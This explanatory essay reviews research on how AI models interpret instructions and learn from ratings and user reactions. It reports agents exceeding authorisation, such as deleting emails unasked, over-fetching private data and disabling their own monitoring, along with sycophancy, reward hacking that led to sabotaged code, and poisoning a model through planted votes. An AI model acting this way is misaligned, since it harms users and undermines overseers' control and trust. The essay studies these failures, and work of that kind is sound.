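An assistant can follow an instruction exactly and still fail the person who gave it. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) describes a user who asks a phone assistant to connect a colleague's earphones so that each of them can listen to a podcast with one earbud. Connecting the earphones satisfies the literal request, but the phone is playing in stereo with the balance shifted to one side, so the assistant also has to switch to mono and centre the balance. Switching to mono pauses the podcast, so the assistant must then restart it.

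Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, who work at the data company Labelbox, tested 16 models on 205 scenarios like this in a simulated iPhone. A model passed only if it met every requirement:

| Model | Scenarios passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-pro | 48.3% |
| GPT-5 | 44.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.5% |

These figures don't estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use. The researchers kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed. The models also couldn't ask the user anything, and all are now at least about a year old.

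Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 partly successful attempts in which the model could have found the missing information. Models often acted without checking calendars or existing settings, turned on a main feature without adjusting the settings it depended on, or made permanent changes where temporary ones were needed. A model that never checks the balance setting can't infer that it matters, however well it interprets the request. Extended thinking raised the pass rates of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 by only about 1.5 points.

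*AURA* (2026) used 100 questions that asked for something narrower than what the user needed, and scored answers from 0 to 1 on how well they covered the unstated need. With GPT-4o mini, an old model, literal answers scored 0.22, an ordinary agent scored 0.73, and an agent with an added step for inferring intent scored 0.80. Most of the improvement over literal answers therefore came without the added step.

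### Acting on permission nobody gave

The opposite error is to infer too much. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Emily asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it also archives several threads and deletes some promotions, though she loses nothing important.

The agent may have been right about what Emily wanted, but that doesn't show that she allowed it to act. A pragmatic reading supports the narrower interpretation, because she could have told the agent to delete the emails if she had wanted it to. CLIPS also sometimes goes beyond the literal request, fetching two keys when a player asks for one but will need both. In the puzzle, though, the player has already decided to open the doors and loses nothing if the robot fetches a second key, whereas Emily had not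 handed over the decision to delete the emails.

The researchers built 286 tasks from 44 real cases in which agents had exceeded their instructions. They tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 in three kinds of agent software, for a total of 6,864 runs. In every task, the agent could do what the user asked without exceeding its authority, but agents took a forbidden action in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the model, its reasoning effort and the software. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.1% at high effort and 19.3% at low effort).

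In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs when they faced only ordinary pressures and in 17.6% when somebody had planted a malicious instruction, so attacks weren't the main cause. Agents also didn't overstep significantly less often when the extra action would cause direct harm.

Because the tasks come from known failures, the 19.2% figure probably overstates how often agents overstep in everyday work. The benchmark also counts only the forbidden actions listed for each task, so it may miss others.

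Agents that look up private information can overstep in a quieter way. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *OverAct*, give the example of a customer who asks a banking agent to "check my balance". The agent needs one figure but may also fetch past transactions and card details. The paper explains this with a rule for when a cost-minimising agent should use a tool:

use the tool if P(it is needed) > cost of an unnecessary use / (cost of an unnecessary use + cost of leaving out a necessary one)

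If leaving out something necessary is nine times as bad as looking up something unnecessary, the agent should use any tool with more than a 10% chance of being needed. So an agent that treats unhelpfulness as much worse than intrusion will look up a lot. The researchers offer this as an interpretation of the models' behaviour, not as a tested account of what happens inside them.

Seven models, including DeepSeek-v4-Pro, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Max, used between 1.18 and 2.39 times as many tools as they needed. They used almost no extra tools for precise requests, but 2.7 times as many as necessary for vague ones. The list of necessary tools was the same for all versions of a request and was based strictly on the literal words. The result for vague requests is therefore hard to interpret, because someone who asks vaguely about their finances may well want more than one figure. However, human reviewers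 judged most of the extra lookups neutral or unwanted, especially for precise requests.

The researchers reduced the exposure of private data by 43% by making the model justify each planned lookup from the user's request and then discarding any lookups it couldn't justify. Most of the reduction came from the discarding, and asking for justifications alone did much less.

These errors also occur outside tests. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring.

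### Withdrawing an inference that proves wrong

An assistant that infers what an instruction leaves unstated should be able to stop when its inferences keep failing, while still trusting the instruction's literal words. The block-building experiment by Bila and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. When an instruction left out a detail, the natural guess was that it matched the previous stack, but this guess was reliable with only one of the two speakers.

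| Model | Made the natural guess with the reliable speaker | Made it with the unreliable speaker |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.8% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92.4% | 92.4% |

The second column covers instructions where feedback had suggested that the guess was likely to fail. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro partly abandoned the guess, while Claude Opus 4.5 kept making it as before. All three still built correctly from complete instructions more than 95% of the time and remained confident about them with both speakers. The two models that adapted had therefore separated what the speaker stated from what the models had inferred.

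When the reliable speaker replaced the unreliable one, GPT-5.1 soon went back to making confident inferences, as people did, but Gemini 2.5 Pro kept treating the new speaker as unreliable. An assistant with this fault could interpret one user too literally after misjudging another in the same conversation.

Withdrawing the inference gave the models no information about which colour or number to use instead. They couldn't ask in this version of the task, so they could only guess differently or lower their confidence.

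### When a question is worth its cost

If an answer would settle the matter, an assistant should ask when

P(its best guess is wrong) × cost of a wrong guess > cost of asking

Suppose an assistant is 90% sure which of two files its user wants changed, and asking takes a minute of the user's time. If a wrong change takes 5 minutes to undo, guessing wastes an average of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 minutes, so the assistant should go ahead. If a wrong change overwrites an hour's work, guessing wastes an average of 0.1 × 60 = 6 minutes, so the assistant should ask, even though it is just as confident.

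An assistant that is uncertain should ask a question only if the answer could change what it does. In one CLIPS puzzle, the player asks the robot to unlock a red door. There are two red doors, and the robot can't tell which gem the player wants. One of the doors leads to both likely gems, so the robot can unlock that door without asking.

In the version of the block-building task that allowed questions (10 points for a correct structure, −10 for a wrong one and −5 for a question), each session had 40 instructions, 12 of them incomplete from each speaker. We can compare three simple strategies, assuming no building mistakes, with the scores implied by the models' average accuracy and number of questions:

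| Strategy or model | Questions per session | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only the unreliable speaker | 12 | 340 |
| Ask about every incomplete instruction | 24 | 280 |
| Never ask and always match the previous stack | 0 | 240 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 | about 225 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | about 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.75 | about 166 |

All three models scored lower than a perfect builder who never asked questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro built more structures correctly than GPT-5.1 (85.6% against 73.1%), but the penalty for its questions outweighed the gain from its higher accuracy.

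Training can make models better at asking clarifying questions. For *SpeakRL*, Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) created 25,000 conversations about tasks such as booking a restaurant, with ambiguities that only the user could resolve. During training, the model wrote its reasoning in one marked section and any question in another. It received one reward for using this format correctly and another, from a language model judge, for asking relevant, specific and clear questions. It received no direct reward for completing the task.

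On a standard set of booking conversations with simulated users, the model completed 46.2% of tasks after training, up from 25.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.0, a much larger but now old model, completed 44.1%. The comparison favours the trained model because the researchers based its training conversations on the same collection. The reward did not explicitly penalise unnecessary questions, but the model's conversations did not get longer after training.

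Asking the user may also reduce unauthorised actions. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of authorisation, agents exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs where they consulted the user before finishing the task and in 21.6% of runs where they didn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, software, reasoning effort and type of task. But they didn't assign agents to ask or not to ask, so the circumstances that led an agent to ask may also have made it more careful.

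The simulated user in those tests always replied, refused any forbidden action the agent proposed and never tired of questions. Real users may be away, or may start approving requests without reading them. Each extra question then takes up the user's time and makes them less likely to notice an important one.

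## Ratings, comparisons and user reactions in training language models

A user who approves an agent's request without reading it may lose a file, but when developers train a model on people's approval, misreading a reaction can change how the model treats all its users. Developers collect many of these reactions as comparisons, in which a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one.

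### How a comparison becomes a reward

The standard method uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which is Boltzmann-rational choice with only two options:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

Developers train a reward model to give scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If 73% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the best-fitting difference in reward is log(0.73/0.27), or about 1, and if 90% prefer A, it is about 2.2. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, skips the separate reward model but uses the same formula to link rewards to choices.

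The formula has no term for who the rater is or what the developers asked for. Suppose a user wants to know which mushrooms in their garden are safe to eat. Answer A declines and recommends an expert, while answer B explains how to recognise several edible species. The developers ask half the raters to pick the less harmful answer, and 88% of them choose A. They ask the other half to pick the more helpful answer, and 88% of them choose B. In the pooled data each answer wins half the time, so the formula gives both answers the same reward, even though each group had a clear preference.

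The record also omits the reason for each choice. A rater may have picked A because it was cautious, short or polite, and Peng and colleagues point out that a comparison alone doesn't reveal which. No rater saw a third answer that described the deadly lookalikes and then recommended an expert. Raters might have preferred that answer to both, so a vote for A may mean only that A was the less bad of the two.

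Pooling preferences from different people causes a further problem, which *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) illustrates with a cycle. Two thirds of raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, as would happen if three equal groups ranked the answers ABC, BCA and CAB. To fit these preferences, the formula would have to give each answer a reward 0.69 higher than the next one in the cycle, which is impossible, so its best fit gives all three the same reward.

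Dong and colleagues proved that this creates a trade-off. A reward model that distinguishes answers more finely discards less information about people's preferences, but it also has to reconcile more of these cycles. In their tests on synthetic data and three real datasets, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

### Judging outcomes and judging decisions

Even a single careful rater may not be comparing what the formula assumes. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, studied people who compare short clips of behaviour. Most earlier work assumed that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox and colleagues proposed that people prefer the clip with less regret, meaning the one that falls less far short of the best possible decisions. When actions have predictable results, this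 is:

regret = best total achievable from the start of the clip − (reward during the clip + best total achievable from its end)

In one of their examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In another clip, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. Suppose that a crash costs 100 and a scrape costs 1:

| Clip | Best total from the start | Reward during the clip | Best total from the end | Regret |
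|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds towards the wall | 0 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Escapes with a scrape | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The first clip has the higher total reward, but most people would presumably prefer the second. Regret is closely related to the advantage that MacGlashan and colleagues used to explain praise, but it compares each action with the best available action instead of with what the learner usually does.

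Knox and colleagues tested the idea by teaching people a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50, and most moves lost one or two. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The regret model predicted these preferences with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the total-reward model and 0.69 for guessing. The regret model therefore gave people's actual choices a typical probability of about 57%, while the total-reward model gave them 54%.

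The regret model's advantage was small in prediction but larger in learning. With few preferences, it more often learned a reward function that led to near-optimal driving, though both models succeeded with many. The researchers had collected some of the data specifically to help the total-reward model because, without that data, it did worse than random driving.

One reason is that comparing total rewards can leave it unclear what people want. If two clips have the same number of steps, adding a constant to the reward for every step raises both totals equally, so the predicted preference doesn't change. Comparing the clips therefore can't establish whether each step should add or subtract a point. If each step adds a point, the best plan is to keep driving and never arrive.

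*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) notes that many systems train on human preferences and assume they reflect total reward. The assumption matters less for chatbots than for robots, because chatbot raters usually compare single answers, where preferences based on reward and on advantage are largely the same. It could matter more as raters judge long stretches of work. For example, an agent that backs up files before editing them has less to show after ten steps than one that starts editing at once.

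### Changing what raters do

Instead of looking for a better model of raters, developers can ask raters to behave more like the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with the delivery game. They randomly assigned people to groups that they steered towards total reward, towards regret or towards neither:

| What the researchers did | People per group | Closer to total reward? | Closer to regret? |
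|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the total reward or regret of each clip | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught it in one game and tested people in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changed the wording of the question | 9 | Yes | Not significantly |

The last method is the easiest to use. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the others answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The effects were small. In a version of the game with random outcomes, one question was meant to draw attention to expected results but significantly moved people towards regret. So wording can change what a preference means, but not always in the way developers intend.

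The learned reward functions also improved in most of these conditions, but getting people to conform to a model helps only if the model is a good one. In the one exception, people who had learned to calculate total reward followed that model closely, yet the learner did worse with their answers than with the control group's. The researchers attribute this to the information that total reward hides.

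The groups were small, and everyone knew the true rewards in advance. People who rate chatbots have vaguer standards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which raters had wide discretion in interpreting principles such as harmlessness and often disagreed about them. They suggest that developers treat ratings as survey answers, which depend on how the question is asked.

### Reactions in conversation

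Most users never fill in a survey, but they do react to a model's answers in their replies. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, sorted these reactions into praise and four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out a mistake, correcting it, and asking for something that was missing. They labelled just over 100 real conversations by hand and found that more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative.

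Finding feedback in millions of conversations requires automation. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, each conversation in full, along with some worked examples. It found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of what it flagged wasn't feedback.

Such a classifier also needs a rule for ambiguous replies. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) uses a prompt that includes two instructions for the model: moving on to the next stage often counts as positive, but the model should "lean towards negative if it sounds neutral". Together, these rules form a rough theory of why people reply as they do.

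Praise can be an unreliable sign of a good answer. Liu and colleagues found that the requests behind praised answers were slightly more toxic than average, because users tended to praise a model for going along with improper requests. In one of their two datasets, many users were trying to get round the model's safeguards and praised it to encourage harmful answers. A model trained to earn praise would learn to comply with such requests.

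The researchers therefore concentrated on complaints. GPT-4o mini rewrote answers that users had criticised, either with the criticism or from scratch, and they trained two smaller models on the results. The scores below are for training on conversations from WildChat, a collection of everyday exchanges with chatbots:

| Model and test | Rewritten from scratch | Rewritten with the criticism |
|---|---|---|
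| Vicuna-7B, short questions | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| Mistral-7B, short questions | 5.77 | 6.32 |
| Vicuna-7B, long and complex questions | 27.97 | 23.38 |
| Mistral-7B, long and complex questions | 51.66 | 31.80 |

One explanation Liu and colleagues give for the losses is that the complex questions already state clearly what the user wants. A model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow explicit instructions less closely.

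Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the way researchers measure success is at fault. They had models revise answers with and without the user's feedback. On real conversations, feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. When only the revision written with feedback had fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred it to the other revision only 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one.

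This weakens the case against feedback, but the evidence has gaps. The study used an automatic check to judge whether each problem had been fixed, and on the real conversations its results agreed only weakly with those of human reviewers. The check also measured whether the revision addressed the feedback, which favours revisions written with the feedback in view. The study didn't train a model, so it shows that feedback helps to repair an answer, but not that feedback teaches a model to write better ones, which is harder to show.

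In tests with errors the researchers had planted, where the check was much more reliable, even vague complaints helped. The small model fixed 49% of errors unaided, 60% when told only that something was wrong, 66% when told what was wrong, and 81% when told how to fix it.

Scope was also a problem in the study. A model that screened the real feedback judged that only 48% of it should apply to everyone who asks the same question. The rest was like feedback from a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan.

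### Learning from the next message

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid sorting reactions into types. Their method has the model look again at its own answer after it has seen the user's reply, and asks which words it would now be less likely to write:

training signal for a word = log P(word, given the conversation and the user's reply) − log P(word, given the conversation alone)

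In one example, a user asks for only YES or NO, the model answers with a whole sentence, and the user complains. If the complaint reduces the probability of the first unwanted word from 0.5 to 0.05, that word's signal is −2.3. If it raises the probability of "YES" from 0.6 to 0.66, the signal for "YES" is +0.1. Training then makes the unwanted word less likely and "YES" slightly more likely.

The researchers trained four models on 14,000 real conversations. Most scores rose a little, with Qwen3-8B, for example, going from 49.3 to 51.9 on a test of general helpfulness. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on that test but lost 1.2 on difficult technical questions. The method needs no labels because it relies on the model's existing ability to interpret a complaint, so any misinterpretation affects the training.

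Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, shows how much harm misreading users' reactions can do over time. Small models spent each day on tasks such as online shopping for simulated users, then trained each night on the attempts that a separate classifier judged successful. An early classifier read "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as full praise. The second version also mistook polite ways of giving up for success, and three of the five models that learned from it collapsed after the first night. A third version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, and ignored the reaction if not. Four of its five models stayed close to the best achievable performance for two weeks, but their performance had declined by day 60 because clear verdicts were scarce.

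In a customer-service test, customers couldn't see whether the agent had completed the task. The classifier interpreted their reactions correctly, but in 80% of the attempts it selected for training, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it. Better pragmatic inference can't solve this problem, because these customers meant their thanks but were wrong about the outcome.

Some developers use people's behaviour as a substitute for their stated opinions. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), a chatbot trained to favour messages that got a reply produced more controversial messages than any other version, perhaps because provocation keeps people talking. Favouring messages that led to long and joyful replies cut the share of controversial ones from 17% to 8.5%.

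### Votes from strangers

Votes on social media are plentiful, but the voters aren't rating an assistant. In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) used votes on the discussion site Reddit to teach models to "read the room". They trained a reward model on about 400,000 comments from 14,000 communities. Given the original post and neighbouring comments, it predicted whether a comment would score at least 40% as many points as the comment it replied to. It was right 71% of the time.

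The researchers used this reward to train six models with between 70 million and 8 billion parameters, either on ordinary chatbot conversations or on Reddit threads. All six improved at recognising humour, but by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The side effects depended on the training conversations:

| Measure | Ordinary conversations | Reddit threads |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising sentiment | Better in five models | Better in one |
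| Toxic language | Less in five models | Less in three, more in three |
| Truthfulness | Worse in all six | Worse in three, better in three |

Scott and Roberts say that factuality fell in every condition. Their results support this for models trained on ordinary conversations, but the three Pythia models scored higher on truthfulness after training on Reddit threads. The fall in the first group is still more informative, because those models never trained on Reddit comments, so the loss probably came from the reward. Voters may favor a comment because it is funny or agrees with them, whether or not it is true.

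Adding the community's name and the time of posting made the reward model better at predicting votes. A pragmatic learner could use those facts to discount votes that a comment got because of its audience or timing. But this system used the predicted vote itself as the reward, so anything that attracted votes counted as quality. When the researchers trained Falcon-1B with the better predictor, it became more toxic and more sycophantic than it had been before any training. The second model they tested, Pythia-1B, didn't show the same harm.

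### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and bad ideas. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and that this had weakened the main reward that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

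A thumbs-up can mean that an answer is correct, that it is pleasant to read, or that the user feels supported. A reward that counts every thumbs-up equally takes approval at face value, and training on it will favour whichever of these is easiest to produce.

But OpenAI's account doesn't establish that the ratings caused the problem. The update combined several changes, including some to how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI said that each had looked beneficial alone but that together they may have caused the problem. It called this an early assessment and published no experiment that removed only the thumbs-up reward. Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the standard tests looked good and users in a trial seemed to like the model. The trial also relied on users' approval, so it was poorly suited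 to detecting a model that had become too good at winning that approval.

### Ratings meant to steer

The raters discussed so far have been sincere, though sometimes vague or misinformed. Pragmatic inference also relies on their cooperation, but people who know their ratings will shape a system may have other aims.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments in which participants accepted or rejected offers to split a sum of money. If they rejected an offer, both sides got nothing. Participants who knew their choices would train an AI to make offers rejected unfair offers more often, giving up money to teach the AI to be fair. They did so even when they would never encounter that AI again, and they continued in a later session, when their choices no longer trained an AI.

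These participants were teaching, much like the people who looped over safe tiles in Ho and colleagues' game. A literal learner would overestimate how much they dislike unfair offers in ordinary life. A pragmatic learner could correct for this, but only if it knew that they thought they were training an AI, and the later session suggests that people can keep behaving this way after they no longer have a reason to teach.

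Other raters want to get their own way at everyone else's expense. Suppose five people rate a blunt answer 7, 7, 6, 6 and 4 out of 10, for an average of 6. If the last person, who dislikes bluntness, gives it 0 instead to drag the score down, the average falls to 5.2, while the median stays at 6. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved that with existing methods a single strategic rater can be enough to make the learned behaviour badly wrong. They also proved that with k raters, any method that gives nobody a reason to lie can do k times worse than the best policy.

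A learner can discount extreme ratings to correct for exaggeration. But it will then give too little weight to honest ratings from people with strong views, and everyone else will have a reason to exaggerate more.

An attacker can use their own votes to teach a model a falsehood, without persuading other raters. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hilel and colleagues asked a model to produce either a false statement or a harmless one at random, then gave a thumbs-up whenever it produced the false one. After training on this feedback, the model was more likely to repeat the falsehood to users who had never seen the original prompt. The training treated the vote as a judgment of the answer, although the attacker had set up the choice in order to upvote the falsehood.

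### Same answers, different instructions

If the circumstances of a signal affect what it means, changing them should change what a model learns from the same data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on thousands of coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws the user hadn't asked for. The model then gave malicious answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, for example saying that AI should enslave humans. When the researchers kept the answers the same but had the user request flawed code for a computer security class, the effect almost disappeared.

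Two papers from October 2025 turned this into a technique called inoculation prompting. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on answers that were always in Spanish and in capital letters. When each training prompt included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later used capitals without being told to but still answered in English. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper with the same main title, trained a model on code that works only on the given test cases and added requests for such code to the training prompts. Without the request, the trained model wrote less of this code than a model trained on the unmodified prompts, and it still learned most of the skills the researchers wanted.

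Anthropic researchers later applied the idea to reinforcement learning. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues studied a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks and then misbehaved elsewhere, including sabotaging research code. When they stated in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable in that setting, the misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%, although the model still cheated in more than 99% of cases.

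The experiments don't show that models reason about what their trainers intend. Pragmatic inference of this kind could produce this effect, since a request for flawed code explains why the code is flawed, and the code is then no longer evidence that the assistant should be malicious. But Tan and colleagues suggest a simpler mechanism, which is that training changes a model more when the model gave the example a low probability. If the model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 0.01 without the instruction, the loss is −log 0.01, or 4.6. If the instruction raises that probability to 0.9, the loss is only 0.1, and the model has little left to learn about speaking Spanish. Wichers and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since the prompts that worked best were those that most strongly produced the unwanted behaviour before training.
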